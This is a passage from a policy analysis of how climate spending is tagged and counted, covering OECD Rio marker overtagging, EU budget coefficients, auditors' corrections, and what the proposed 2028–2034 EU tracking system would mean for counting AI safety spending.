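Vague definitions should lead officials to confuse neighbouring aims and to score the same project differently, and both happen. Weikmans and colleagues sorted the projects a second time by what they were about. They report that 56 percent were environmental projects without an adaptation component, 14 percent concerned mitigation, 28 percent had no connection to climate or the environment, and 2 percent could not be classified. These shares add up to 100, so they seem to describe only the rejected projects. Most of the wrong scores therefore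 went to projects with a neighbouring aim. Development Initiatives also found that Sweden scored its core funding for the International Union for Conservation of Nature 2 for adaptation in 2013–2016, while Denmark scored the same activity 1 and Japan scored it 0, though the donors may have had different motives.

The strongest evidence on definitions comes from Denmark's Auditor General, who examined the quality checks on Danish climate aid from 2016 to 2018. Reviewers had disagreed with the original marker on more than half of the project commitments, sometimes because officials had missed a climate objective. The Danish method followed the OECD's guidance, so the guidance itself allowed this much disagreement.

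The evidence on staff is more indirect. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found less overtagging in countries with more effective governments, which is consistent with less diligent scoring elsewhere. Weikmans and colleagues note that in some countries foreign ministry staff score projects with no more information than the public database contains. Neither study compares trained scorers with untrained ones.

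Carelessness should also produce mistakes in both directions, and in the early years it did. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 3,254 mitigation projects that donors had failed to mark, compared with 2,798 marked correctly. A government trying to inflate its figures would be unlikely to leave such projects unmarked.

The same researchers nevertheless found signs that politics in donor countries influenced the scores, even after accounting for the real content of the projects. For each additional percentage point of green seats in parliament, the share of projects that donors marked as climate-related was about 0.1 percentage points higher. Overtagging was lower under left-wing governments, perhaps because they preferred to fund real climate projects. The researchers call the effects relatively small, but donors had marked only 1.6 percent of all projects, so 0.1 points is about a sixteenth of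 that share. In some versions of the analysis, the results on green seats were not statistically significant, and we cannot tell from a correlation across 21 countries what an official was thinking. In the published article, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011) still conclude that voters' environmental preferences and governments' ideology systematically influence the scores.

Stronger evidence comes from Australia. Wood and Leng (2025), in *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid*, followed individual projects from year to year. They looked for cases where the government had changed its own score instead of re-scoring projects themselves, so their results don't depend on how an outsider reads a short description. The share of Australian projects scored 1 for adaptation rose from 6 percent in 2018 to 24 percent in 2019 and 56 percent in 2023. About 45 percent of the projects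 scored 1 in 2019 were existing projects that had not counted as adaptation the year before. That figure is approximate because project names and codes were inconsistent.

One of them was a transport programme in Papua New Guinea that had started in 2016. Its description did not change, and Australia has spent $229 million on it since raising the score. At Australia's default coefficient of 30 percent, that spending would add about $69 million to its climate finance. More than half of Australia's general budget support from 2019 onwards also had a score of 1, although the OECD excludes such support from the Rio markers. This was mostly because of a single year.

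The new scores didn't follow need either. From 2019, the predicted chance that a project would receive a score of 1 was 55 percent in the countries least vulnerable to climate change and 40 percent in the most vulnerable. Before then, the chance had tended to be higher in more vulnerable countries.

Wood and Leng think the break in 2019 is so sharp that it must reflect a policy decision, possibly made to meet spending promises for 2016–2020. Several aid workers told them that staff had been asked that year to find existing projects with any possible link to climate change, but Wood and Leng could not confirm this. Vague definitions and careless staff cannot explain the jump by themselves, since neither changed suddenly in 2019. But they do explain why it was possible, because the government would have had more trouble moving so many projects across a clear boundary between 0 and 1.

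The wider trend is more mixed than Australia's case. According to Development Initiatives, the share of bilateral aid with a climate score has risen from 7 to 27 percent since 2009, when rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance. Over roughly the same period, scores came closer to the OECD's sector guidance. The average match for mitigation rose from 50 percent in 2010 to 74 percent in 2022, although much of the improvement came in the first year. Donors may well have become both more careful about following the guidance and more eager to find climate objectives.

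### The replies and the quality controls

Practitioners sometimes defend the rise in scores of 1 as "mainstreaming", which means considering climate change in the design of every project. Wood and Leng agree that this is good practice but doubt that it explains the Australian figures, since nobody can redesign so many projects within a year. Mainstreaming also doesn't always justify a 1. A project should score 1 only if it was shaped to help the country adapt, and making a road withstand heavier floods is not enough by itself.

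The OECD has accepted part of the criticism. According to Weikmans and colleagues, its own review of adaptation projects from 2010 and 2011 found that descriptions of projects scored 2 generally showed a focus on adaptation, while descriptions of those scored 1 "seldom made the adaptation objective explicit". Some donors have also checked their own scores. A Swedish review found only half of the adaptation scores correct, and Finland and Switzerland reported similar levels of overtagging.

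The OECD is more confident about its separate count of progress towards the $100 billion goal, which it says rests on "best-available data and a robust accounting framework". IISD's *USD 100 billion climate finance goal exceeded for 3 years* puts the 2024 total at $136.7 billion. *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, from the campaign network Eurodad, objects that, without an agreed definition of climate finance, the count reflects a largely donor-driven view. The re-scoring studies can't settle this dispute because they covered only aid projects, while the total also includes export credits and private money that public funds helped to attract.

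Most of the donors that Development Initiatives interviewed check their scores in some way. A project's designer usually proposes the score, and a separate team then checks a sample or the whole portfolio. Several officials stressed that their reviewers work outside the ministries and have no responsibility for meeting the climate targets that politicians announce. Most countries also bring in independent climate experts. In the United States, departments sent a central team a broad list of possible climate spending, and the team decided how much of each item to count.

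In some countries the reviewers score a project without reference to the original decision, but in most they know what it was. This probably matters a good deal, because a reviewer who sees a 1 only has to decide whether it is defensible, and under a vague rule it often will be. Reviewers do challenge project managers who claim a 1 for a project that was designed with an "environment perspective" but has no explicit climate objective. They find it much harder to challenge a claim that climate was the fundamental reason for a project, because that depends on the donor's motives.

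The OECD's statisticians also check the scores, line by line for some countries, but they do not publish these assessments and have no authority to correct a score. Weikmans and colleagues propose that donors no longer make the final decision. The donor would suggest that a project counts as adaptation finance, the receiving country would have to agree, and an international committee under the UN climate convention would confirm it.

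## The EU climate coefficients of 0, 40 and 100 percent, 2014–2027

The European Union applies a version of the Rio markers to its whole budget, not only to aid. In 2011 the European Commission, which manages the budget, announced that at least 20 percent of EU spending in 2014–2020 should serve climate objectives. It chose this target instead of a dedicated climate fund, according to *EU climate action* (2020), a press release from the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. The Commission then needed a way to add up climate spending across farm payments, railways, research and regional development.

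The Commission kept the OECD's three levels and gave each one a fixed percentage. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), the main audit of the method, sets out the scale:

- **100 percent** for spending with a significant expected contribution to climate objectives;
- **40 percent** for a moderate contribution;
- **0 percent** for an insignificant contribution or none.

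No derivation of the 40 percent coefficient seems to be public. The auditors trace the scale to the Rio markers, which contain no percentages, and to a 2011 Commission budget paper, but they cite no calculation for the figure. It falls within the 30 to 50 percent range that most aid donors use for a Rio marker score of 1, and those donors could rarely explain their figures either.

### From a budget to a counted amount

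In much of the EU system, an official assigns each activity to an intervention field, a standard category such as railways or water management, instead of judging the funder's purpose. Each field has a fixed coefficient, so the calculation is short:

climate contribution = estimated cost × coefficient of the intervention field

The Recovery and Resilience Facility, a fund of grants and loans that helps EU countries recover from the COVID-19 pandemic, uses coefficients set by intervention field. The law behind it lists 181 fields, of which 64 have a coefficient of 40 or 100 percent, according to *Green transition* (2024), an audit of the fund by the European Court of Auditors.

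Portugal, for example, planned to spend €300 million from the fund on making private buildings more energy-efficient. Energy efficiency measures normally have a coefficient of 40 percent, so €120 million would count as climate spending. If the renovations save an average of at least 30 percent of primary energy (which includes the losses in producing and delivering it), the measure qualifies for a field with a coefficient of 100 percent, and the whole €300 million counts. Because the rule uses an average, a renovation that saves only 10 percent can count in full if others in the same measure save enough.

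Setting a coefficient for each field leaves officials fewer judgements to make. Two officials who assign a project to the same field must count the same amount, and they don't have to guess the funder's motives. But an unsuitable coefficient distorts the figures of every country that uses the field. A safety marker built this way would give TrustLLM the coefficient of its field, however much testing the partners had planned.

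### Higher targets and a shift towards expected effect

For 2021–2027 the Commission first proposed a climate target of 25 percent, and the EU settled on 30 percent. Individual programmes have their own targets; the European Court of Auditors lists 35 percent for the research programme Horizon Europe and 60 percent for the Connecting Europe Facility, which funds transport, energy and digital networks. Under the recovery fund, each country had to devote at least 37 percent of its allocation to climate action.

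The Commission also moved further away from scoring spending by its stated purpose and toward scoring it by its expected effect on the climate. In the recovery fund, an activity should receive a coefficient of 100 percent for a substantial contribution, 40 percent for a positive contribution that is more than marginal, and 0 percent for a neutral or insignificant effect. The threshold for energy savings follows this approach. New fields for regional spending exclude facilities dedicated to transporting fossil fuels.

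The earlier method classified some spending by its purpose and some by its expected effect. The Commission counted "greening" payments, which reward farmers for certain environmental practices, because the law behind them refers to climate objectives. Their effect on emissions was "highly uncertain, but probably low", according to an evaluation the Commission published. The Commission also counted a rural development priority for restoring ecosystems at 100 percent because it expected a significant effect, although the priority had no stated climate objective.

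Scoring by expected effect can give a high coefficient to projects whose main purpose is not climate action. Only 4 percent of the Connecting Europe Facility's transport projects, by value, cited sustainable and efficient transport as their main objective. Few of the Facility's railway projects would therefore score 2 under the OECD's rules, yet the Commission counted its railway spending at 100 percent. That would be reasonable if the railways cut emissions substantially, but the Commission sets the coefficients in advance and does not later compare the expected effect with the actual one.

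### How €216 billion became €144 billion

In June 2021 the Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion, or 20.1 percent of its 2014–2020 budget, on climate action, just above the target. The auditors had warned a year earlier that the method overestimated the contribution of some farm schemes. In 2022 they published their own estimate of about €144 billion, or 13 percent.

The European Court of Auditors kept the Commission's three coefficients and checked whether each large category of spending had the right one. It used scientific studies, the Commission's evaluations and samples of projects from earlier audits, and covered every programme that accounted for more than 2 percent of reported climate spending. The table below shows the largest corrections, in billions of euros. The figures are the Court's, except for some of its coefficients, which are calculated from the size of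 the correction.

| Spending | Counted by the Commission | Commission's coefficient | Auditors' coefficient | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payments to farmers, except greening | 17.5 | 40% of a 20% share | 0% | 17.5 |
| Farming in areas with natural constraints | 16.1 | 100% | 0% | 16.1 |
| Rural services and local development | 11.6 | 40% | 0% | 11.6 |
| Environmental and climate schemes on farms | 15.7 | 100% | 40% | 9.4 |
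| Organic farming | 7.5 | 100% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Railways, Connecting Europe Facility | 15.3 | 100% | 40% | 9.2 |
| Electricity, Connecting Europe Facility | 2.8 | 100% | 40% | 1.7 |
| Sum | 86.5 | | | 70.0 |

The five farming and rural rows add up to €59.1 billion, more than 80 percent of the total overstatement. Three smaller corrections make up the remaining €2 billion or so. The auditors cut €0.7 billion for burning biomass, which can emit as much greenhouse gas as fossil fuels, and about €0.3 billion for research projects with a weak link to climate. They also found that the Commission had included €1.5 billion of national governments' money in the EU's total for the European Social Fund.

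The correction for direct payments is the largest and the strangest. These payments support farmers' incomes, and farmers can lose part of the money if they break rules on the environment, food safety or animal welfare. The Commission treated 20 percent of the payments as relevant to climate, using this share as a stand-in for the penalty, and then applied the 40 percent coefficient. It therefore counted 8 percent of the payments (0.20 × 0.40) as climate spending. This came to €17.5 billion, which implies payments of about €219 billion.

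The auditors found that real penalties were far below 20 percent, that small farmers were exempt, and that the rules might only require what farmers already did. They also argued that the coefficient should be 0, because 8 percent is an insignificant contribution on the Commission's own scale. That conclusion is debatable, because a scale of three values exaggerates small differences, and even 2 percent of the payments would be more than €4 billion. But the size of a penalty is poor evidence of how much an activity helps the climate, and the Commission seems to have had little else to support its figure.

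The other farming corrections have firmer support. Payments for areas with natural constraints keep people farming difficult land they might otherwise abandon. This helps prevent wildfires, but it also maintains production, with its emissions, and stops forests from growing back. The auditors sampled 17 rural services projects, of which ten concerned local roads and only two had a link to climate action. In two samples of local development projects, they found such a link in one of 78 projects and one of 18.

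The auditors counted railways at 40 percent, as the EU's regional funds already did for similar projects. The regional funds counted similar electricity transmission projects at 0 percent, so the auditors' 40 percent for electricity was generous by comparison. The auditors also found ten air transport projects in the EU's research programme that had different coefficients despite similar descriptions and objectives.

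The auditors describe their figures as indicative. Their 13 percent includes €28 billion of greening payments, which they accepted because the payments met the Commission's criteria, even though studies found that greening changed farming practices on only 2 to 5 percent of farmland. Without these payments, the share would be about 11 percent. In the Commission's favour, the auditors cite a study that found the regional funds' coefficients generally reflected their climate contribution, and their own corrections to those funds' figures were small.

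The law fixed the coefficients for the regional funds but not for the Connecting Europe Facility, so the Commission was free to change the facility's coefficients. It applied the facility's 2021–2027 coefficients to its 2014–2020 projects, which raised their climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without this change, the Commission's total would have been about €206 billion, or 19.2 percent, and the EU would have missed its target even before the auditors' corrections.

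### The Commission's defence

The Commission accepted that its figures are approximate but denied that they are unreliable. In a statement quoted by The Brussels Times (2022), it argued that many of the alleged weaknesses are "necessary features of a methodology that aggregates expenditure across different programmes". These programmes run over different periods, and some are managed jointly with national governments. The Commission also values the method because it is easy to apply and creates little administrative work.

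This defence is partly sound, because nobody could draw up a separate climate account for every farm payment in the EU, and any single total for such different programmes will involve rough assumptions. But the need for approximation does not explain why similar railways had coefficients of 100 percent in one programme and 40 percent in another. It also does not explain why the auditors' corrections all lowered the total, since honest approximations should err in both directions. However, the auditors mainly examined money the Commission had already counted, so they were less likely to find climate spending it had missed.

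The Commission has also argued that the method must stay stable so that figures remain predictable and comparable. It gave this reason for only partly accepting the auditors' recommendation, in an earlier report, to correct the coefficients for rural development. That argument is hard to reconcile with its decision to raise the Connecting Europe Facility's figures retroactively.

### The audit of the recovery fund

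By February 2024, national plans for the recovery fund contained €275 billion of climate spending, or 42.5 percent of €648 billion, above the 37 percent target. The European Court of Auditors checked both the coefficients in the law and how countries had applied them.

They objected to the law's coefficients for three types of activity. They would lower those for some railways and electricity grids from 100 to 40 percent, and the one for highly efficient new buildings from 40 percent to 0, on the grounds that a new building saves no energy. That argument is questionable, because an efficient new building may use less energy than the ordinary one that would otherwise have been built. Together the three changes would remove €34.5 billion from the climate total and lower the climate share to about 37.1 percent, so the fund as a whole would barely meet the target. Because the target applied to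 each country separately, some countries might well miss it.

The auditors then examined 24 investments in Greece, Croatia, Portugal and Slovakia. Countries could split an investment into parts with different coefficients, and this sample contained 55 measures or parts of measures that counted towards the climate target. The auditors considered 36 of the coefficients appropriate and 19 not entirely justified, because the activity did not fit the intervention field the country had chosen. When they moved 12 of these 19 activities to fields that fit better, they found an overstatement of at least €430 million.

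Some of the mismatches are easy to see:

- Slovakia filed tourism plans for two national parks under adaptation to climate change, at 100 percent. The auditors would have filed them under tourism, at 0.
- Croatia filed the digital part of a water supply programme under water management, at 40 percent. The auditors considered it a government IT project, at 0.
- Greece filed an investment on Mount Parnitha under adaptation, at 100 percent. The auditors preferred nature protection, at 40 percent.
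- Slovakia gave a positive coefficient to administrative costs, including the salaries of existing staff.

In other cases, a measure's description fitted the field, but the actual project differed from the description. A Portuguese measure for adapting forests to climate change, tagged at 100 percent, paid for architectural designs and renovation work for civil protection centres in rural areas. The auditors considered this spending only moderately relevant to adaptation.

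The auditors chose large investments relevant to their questions, not a random sample, so the 19 doubtful cases out of 55 do not give an error rate for the whole fund. But this evidence is in one respect clearer than the re-scoring of aid projects, because the auditors had the national plans as well as short summaries and could compare an activity with a list of categories instead of judging a donor's motive. They believe the Commission should have noticed the mismatches when it assessed the plans.

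Splitting investments into parts could have prevented some of the errors, but countries did so unevenly. Only Croatia separated structural work from energy-saving work in its building renovations. Ten of the 24 investments had no split and counted at 100 percent, and the auditors found possible overestimates in at least seven of them. Across the whole fund, unsplit measures accounted for 44 percent of the expected climate contribution.

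In this fund, whether an activity gets 40 or 100 percent matters more than the exact value of the middle coefficient. Activities with a coefficient of 100 percent supplied 85 percent of the climate total. If the EU had set the middle coefficient at 20 percent instead of 40, the reported share would have fallen only from 42.5 to about 39 percent. The same change would have a much larger effect in climate aid, where most of the money has a score of 1.

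### Harmful spending is not subtracted

The lowest coefficient is 0, so spending that raises emissions counts the same as spending that does not affect them. Suppose a region spends €100 million on solar power and €100 million on a motorway. Its climate total is €100 million, the same as if the second €100 million had gone to libraries. The 2022 audit recommended that the Commission identify and report potentially harmful spending, as France already does in its national budget.

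The method can count harmful spending as a climate contribution. The auditors judged that the ten local roads in their sample had a negative climate impact, but the Commission counted spending in that category at 40 percent. Direct payments to farmers may be a much larger example. Modelling studies cited by the European Court of Auditors suggest that without these payments, the EU's farm emissions would be 2.5 to 4.2 percent lower because farmers would produce less. Higher emissions outside the EU would offset some of that reduction. The payments also help farms cope with climate shocks, so they may support adaptation while hindering mitigation.

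As a partial safeguard, the recovery fund only finances measures that "do no significant harm" to six environmental objectives, including the two for climate. This rule can exclude the most harmful projects, but it does not lower the climate total to account for lesser harm from the projects that are funded. It also exempts some energy measures that the EU added after the 2022 energy crisis.

The Commission's guidance let measures with a 100 percent climate coefficient pass the check for harm to the climate objective without a full assessment. The European Court of Auditors found that authorities therefore did not examine whether a large public transport project in Portugal would later save enough emissions to offset those from its construction. An incorrect coefficient could thus exempt a measure from the assessment that might have revealed the error.

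A safety marker with the same scale could not show the effect of capability spending. A government that kept its safety projects and doubled its spending on more powerful models would report the same safety total as before. Whether capability spending counts as harm is much more disputed than whether a motorway raises emissions, but a marker whose lowest value is 0 has no way to record harm at all.

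### Planned money counts even if nobody spends it

The Commission's €216 billion total for climate spending in 2014–2020 combined three kinds of figures. The figures for the farm and regional funds were planned amounts, those for the Connecting Europe Facility and the research programme were commitments, and those for the European Social Fund were money already spent. Based on the European Court of Auditors' breakdown, planned amounts made up about €154 billion, or 71 percent of the total, and the Social Fund's actual spending made up less than 3 percent.

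In the project-based funds that the auditors checked, 41 to 68 percent of the budgeted money had reached projects by cut-off dates between the end of 2020 and November 2021. The rest was not necessarily lost, because EU projects often receive payments long after the budget period ends. In 2025, for example, the EU still paid out €5.5 billion for commitments from 2014–2020. But the reported climate total did not fall when projects collapsed or cost less than expected, and the auditors asked the Commission to assess how much money went unused in each budget period.

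The recovery fund's design allows planned and actual spending to differ. It pays countries when they reach agreed milestones and targets, whatever the work actually cost. The estimated cost in the national plan counts towards the climate target, and that figure stays the same if the real cost is lower.

The climate contribution counted for a measure can be much larger than the cost of meeting its target. Portugal set aside €300 million for energy efficiency, initially to renovate one million square metres. The funded projects covered ten times that area for €123 million, 41 percent of the estimated cost. If the measure had a coefficient of 100 percent, its original climate contribution would still be €300 million. Portugal later added another €120 million and raised the target to 7.6 million square metres, which the existing projects had already exceeded.

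Low demand can have the same effect. By January 2024, a Greek scheme for charging points had received applications for only 2.7 percent of its final target. In Slovakia, the only target for one adaptation measure was to select projects, so the Commission would pay without knowing whether anyone had completed them.

Countries already have to tell the Commission how much they have paid out for climate objectives under the fund. The Commission does not use these figures to check the 37 percent target, because the law does not require it to. The auditors recommended that it publish them by December 2026 and recalculate the climate share. The recalculation would correct for unspent money without changing the coefficients.

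### The latest climate share

The EU counted almost €64 billion, or 33.0 percent of its budget, as climate spending in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Annual Management and Performance Report for the EU Budget* (2026). The Commission projects €662 billion, or 34 percent, for 2021–2027, against the target of 30 percent. Both figures include the recovery fund.

The recovery fund accounts for €264 billion of the projected total, about two fifths. Farm policy accounts for €146 billion, or 22 percent, compared with nearly half in 2014–2020. Less of the total therefore depends on the most disputed coefficients, but more of it depends on the estimated costs in national plans.

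It is hard to tell how much of the rise from 20.1 to 34 percent reflects greener spending. Some of it probably does, since the auditors found that the recovery fund's target had prompted countries to include climate measures in their plans. But the coefficients and the mix of programmes also changed, and the current period has no equivalent of the auditors' 13 percent estimate. The 2025 figure has the same weakness as the earlier totals, because it is based mainly on adopted budgets and commitments, not payments.

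Some of the reporting has improved. In 2014–2020 the European Commission did not separate mitigation from adaptation outside its aid programmes. For 2021–2025, it attributes 72 percent of climate spending to mitigation, 18 percent to adaptation and 9 percent to both, and could not assign the remaining 1 percent. It now takes the data for its climate estimates directly from its accounting system, which makes the underlying sums easier to trace but does not help establish whether a coefficient of 40 or 100 percent was right. The Commission acknowledges inconsistencies between the tracking methods of its programmes and has proposed a single method for 2028–2034.

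## The EU tracking system proposed for 2028–2034 and its entries for AI

The Performance Regulation, a draft law the European Commission proposed in July 2025, contains a single method for tracking EU spending and results. More than 50 spending programmes currently have their own tracking rules, with over 5,000 indicators between them. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace these rules with one list of intervention fields from January 2028. Officials would use the list to classify everything the EU budget pays for, from beekeeping to nuclear fusion.

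The list is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025). Each of its 543 fields has four coefficients, one each for limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting the environment and serving social aims. Every coefficient is 0, 40 or 100 percent, as in the current system. Most fields also have indicators. For a social housing renovation, officials would report one indicator for output, the floor area renovated, and one for results, the emissions avoided.

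Every programme would use the same coefficients, so railways, for example, would no longer have different coefficients in different funds. Gender equality has a separate set of scores.

### How money would count towards the 35 percent target

The draft sets a target of at least 35 percent of the 2028–2034 budget for climate and environmental aims, leaving defence and security spending out of the calculation. If an activity serves several of these aims, only its highest coefficient counts:

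counted amount = money committed × highest coefficient for mitigation, adaptation or environment

New railways, for example, have coefficients of 100 percent for mitigation and 40 percent for each of the other two. Under this rule, €100 million spent on new railways counts as €100 million, whereas adding up the three coefficients would give €180 million. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 10/2026* (2026) accepts that the rule should prevent double counting.

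But the rule also means that each activity counts at its highest coefficient. New roads have a coefficient of 0 for mitigation but 40 percent for both adaptation and the environment, so spending €100 million on them would add €40 million to the total. Spending the same amount on modernising a motorway would also add €40 million, through adaptation alone. A region that spent €100 million on new railways and €100 million on new roads would report €140 million of green spending.

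The 35 percent target is not comparable with the current 30 percent target, which covers only climate. The auditors also point out that biodiversity would lose its own target (10 percent of the budget in 2026 and 2027) and has no column in the new list.

### The fields for AI

AI shares field 98 (deployment) and field 344 (research) with data and robotics. Both fields have a coefficient of 0 percent for every aim. The table compares them with some other fields.

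| Field | Activity | Mitigation | Adaptation | Environment | Social | Counts towards the 35% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | AI, data and robotics: deployment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 344 | AI, data and robotics: research | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 347 | Cybersecurity research | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 352 | Research on new digital twins | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 339 | Frontier research | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
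| 370 | Climate science | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 529 | New or upgraded roads | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Neither AI field separates spending on safety from spending on capabilities. The indicators for field 98 include the number of companies that adopt European AI, the added capacity of data centres in megawatts and the size of the "AI-ready workforce". A programme could do well on all three without testing any models. Field 344 uses general research indicators, such as publications, citations and patents. A paper on training larger models and a paper on detecting deception by models would each count as one publication.

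The list separates protective work from the underlying technology in other areas. Cybersecurity has its own fields for deployment and research, and aviation safety monitoring has a field too. A field for AI safety would therefore fit the method. The cybersecurity fields could cover some AI safety work, such as protecting a model from theft, but probably not research on whether a model misleads its users.

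Overlap between fields could also affect how much of an AI project counts towards the green target. Field 352 covers digital twins, which are detailed simulations of things such as vehicles or the Earth, and its title mentions "AI solutions". An AI project on vehicle design would count at 40 percent under field 352 but at 0 under field 344. This overlap could allow the kind of ill-fitting choices of field that auditors found in the recovery fund.

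### What a safety column would and would not do

The Commission's draft list has no column for AI safety. If the EU added one as a fifth column, it would produce a figure for AI safety spending across the whole budget with little extra work, because officials have to assign a field to every activity anyway. The coefficients would also be public, so outsiders could challenge them one by one, as they have with those for roads.

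All AI research in field 344 would have the same coefficient, so the column could misstate spending on safety. If the EU spent €100 million in this field, including €15 million on safety, the column would show nothing at a coefficient of 0, €40 million at 40 percent and €100 million at 100 percent, none of which is close to €15 million. A safety share of this size is plausible, judging by the American grants that analysts sorted by hand.

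The total would also depend on overall spending rather than on spending for safety research. At 40 percent, if the EU doubled safety research from €15 million to €30 million within the same €100 million, the reported figure would stay at €40 million. If it instead kept safety research at €15 million and doubled everything else, the figure would rise to €74 million.

The EU would therefore have to split field 344 before adding the column. One new field could cover research on testing, understanding and controlling AI systems, with a safety coefficient of 100 percent, and the other could cover the remaining research, with a coefficient of 0. The reported figure would then be €15 million, and it would double if spending on safety research doubled. Field 98 would need a similar split to count money for testing systems in use.

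Mixed projects would remain a problem, especially if each can have only one field. The Commission's draft would require "at least one" field for each measure in a national plan. The auditors warned that allowing several could make it unclear which money produced which results. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the member states' negotiating text, would require a single field that "best represents the substance of the activity".

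An official would probably assign TrustLLM, the European language model project, to the general AI field. None of its budget would then count as safety spending, despite its testing platform. If the official chose the safety field, the whole budget would count, including the cost of training the model. A third field for mixed projects, counted at 40 percent, would bring back the guesswork of the middle coefficient. Treating the testing as a separate activity with its own budget would be more accurate, but somebody would have to separate the costs.

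For money that the Commission manages itself, officials would assign fields to the activities in work programmes, the EU's funding plans, before they knew which projects would win grants. A split field would work well for a call devoted to AI safety. Safety work funded through a general call for language models would be much harder to see, because the field would reflect the call rather than the winning proposal.

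The draft would let the Commission amend the list of fields through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation, so it could split field 344 without reopening the whole law. A new column would probably need the agreement of Parliament and the Council, and it might also face resistance. D'Alfonso, Mileusnic and Peters (2026), in *Budget expenditure tracking and performance framework*, note that Parliament had asked for competitiveness and preparedness to be among the principles that apply across the budget. The Commission left both out, despite their major role in its budget plans.

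Even a well-designed column would show only how much money went to safety. To show what the money achieved, a safety field would need a good result indicator, and the auditors found that 134 of the 543 fields have none. The number of models tested would be easy to count, but it is an output. A result indicator would measure something like the number of dangerous faults that developers fixed because of the tests.

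### Frontier research at 40 percent

Field 339 covers frontier research, the training of researchers, and research infrastructure. "Frontier" means basic research in any discipline, not research on the most advanced AI models. The field has a coefficient of 40 percent for mitigation, adaptation and the environment, so the EU would count €800,000 of a €2 million grant for pure mathematics as green spending.

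A footnote allows officials to assign a more specific field "if additional information becomes available" as the activity proceeds. The 40 percent is therefore partly a provisional figure for research whose subject is not yet known. Two other fields with the same footnote, for financial instruments and for innovation in start-ups, have a coefficient of 0.

A provisional 40 percent could be reasonable as an average, but only if officials either leave all projects in the field or reassign all of them. Suppose the field contains €100 million of research, of which €20 million is climate science and the rest belongs in fields with a coefficient of 0:

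- If officials reassign nothing, €40 million counts.
- If they reassign only the climate science, which has a coefficient of 100 percent, the total rises to €52 million (€20 million plus 40 percent of €80 million).
- If they reassign everything, €20 million counts.

The footnote allows officials to reassign projects but doesn't require it, and an authority struggling to meet its target would have reason to reassign only the climate projects. The Council's text omits the Commission's explanatory passage on choosing a more specific field later, which could make correction less likely.

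This could also make the total for AI research too low. A basic research grant on how neural networks learn, for example, might stay in field 339, where 40 percent of it would count as green spending, and be left out of the AI total. Anyone calculating safety's share of AI research would then be dividing by too small a number.

### How much of the target depends on disputed coefficients

The German Environment Agency's *Climate and environmental targeting of the new EU budget for 2028–2034 overestimated* (2026) estimates how far doubtful coefficients could help countries meet their targets. It examines the proposed national and regional partnership plans, through which countries would spend most of their EU farm and regional money. These plans have a climate and environment target of 43 percent, or about €337 billion.

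The agency selected seven fields or groups of fields whose coefficients it considers clearly unjustified, and multiplied their expected budgets by those coefficients. The table combines four of the groups, for which the agency used the same assumptions.

| Spending | Assumed budget, € billion | Coefficient | Counted, € billion | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income support for farmers | 189.5 | 40% | 75.8 | 22.5% |
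| Support for cattle, sheep and other ruminants | 14.5 | 40% | 5.8 | 1.7% |
| Farming in mountain areas | 9.9 | 100% | 9.9 | 2.9% |
| Raw materials, military mobility, air transport and roads | 90.6 | 40% | 36.2 | 10.8% |
| Sum | 304.5 | | 127.7 | 37.9% |

These activities would account for about 38 percent of the green spending the plans need. Adding five more groups, including tourism, hydrogen and nuclear energy, raises the share to 51.5 percent.

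Both figures are rough. The budget for farmers' income support is the midpoint of a range from €133 billion to €246 billion, and it would supply about 16 percent of the target at the low end and 29 percent at the high end. For the last row, the agency had no published budgets, so it assumed that each of the four groups would receive 5 percent of the plans' money, or €22.65 billion. That amount seems to be a mistake, because the agency's own target figures imply plans worth about €783 billion, and 5 percent of that is €39 billion. Using the larger amount would raise the 38 percent to about 46 percent. But nobody knows whether countries would spend close to that much on airports or military transport.

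The scenario also treats every euro counted under these fields as unjustified. The agency cites a Commission study that puts the climate contribution of direct payments to farmers at around 21 percent, not 40. If that figure is right, about half of the counted income support is justified, and the disputed share of the target falls from 38 to about 26 percent. But the study does not account for harmful effects, so 21 percent may be too high.

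Income support is still the agency's strongest example. The new list would count 40 percent of the main income payments, five times the share that the auditors rejected as too high for most direct payments in 2014–2020. The new payments have only a weak link to environmental performance, and the agency expects the minimum standards for receiving them to be lower than the current ones.

To reduce such overestimates, the agency proposes replacing the highest coefficient with the average of the three green ones. This would lower the figure for new roads from 40 to about 27 percent, and for modernised motorways to about 13 percent. It would not change the figure for income support, which has 40 percent in all three columns. Renewable energy research has a coefficient only for mitigation, so its figure would fall from 100 to 33 percent, below that of ordinary farm payments. The agency's proposals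 to correct individual coefficients and publish a short, evidence-based justification for each field seem better. The draft law gives no such justifications.

The European Court of Auditors also considers some coefficients too high. For example, the Commission counts cross-border energy infrastructure at 100 percent, while the auditors would count it at 40 percent, as they did for electricity projects in their 2022 audit. They object that the totals would still come from estimates, not actual spending. They also found many fields so vague that authorities could assign completely different measures to the same one.

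### From a digital tag to a list of digital fields

The EU has already used coefficients to track digital spending. Under the recovery fund, each country had to devote at least 20 percent of its allocation to digital aims, in addition to meeting its climate target. The digital target is a closer precedent for AI than the climate target, but it measured support for digital change, so spending to help companies adopt AI could count towards the 20 percent whether or not anyone had checked that the systems were safe.

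In the draft for 2028–2034, the Commission wants to track most digital spending by adding up the fields in one policy area, "digital technologies and infrastructures", instead of using a digital coefficient. This total would include AI deployment under field 98 but not AI research under field 344, which belongs to the research area. It would also exclude a field for digitalising businesses, although one of that field's indicators is the number of companies that have adopted AI, data analytics or cloud computing. The Commission expects the policy area to cover the large majority of relevant spending. The auditors object that the draft does not explain how the monitoring would work.

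The EU could calculate a safety total the same way, by creating separate fields for safety research and for testing deployed AI systems and adding up the money in them. This would not require a fifth column or any coefficients. The total would miss safety work inside mixed projects, but it would not include a fixed share of every AI project regardless of content. Adding these fields would probably be the easiest change to the proposed system.

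### The negotiations in 2026

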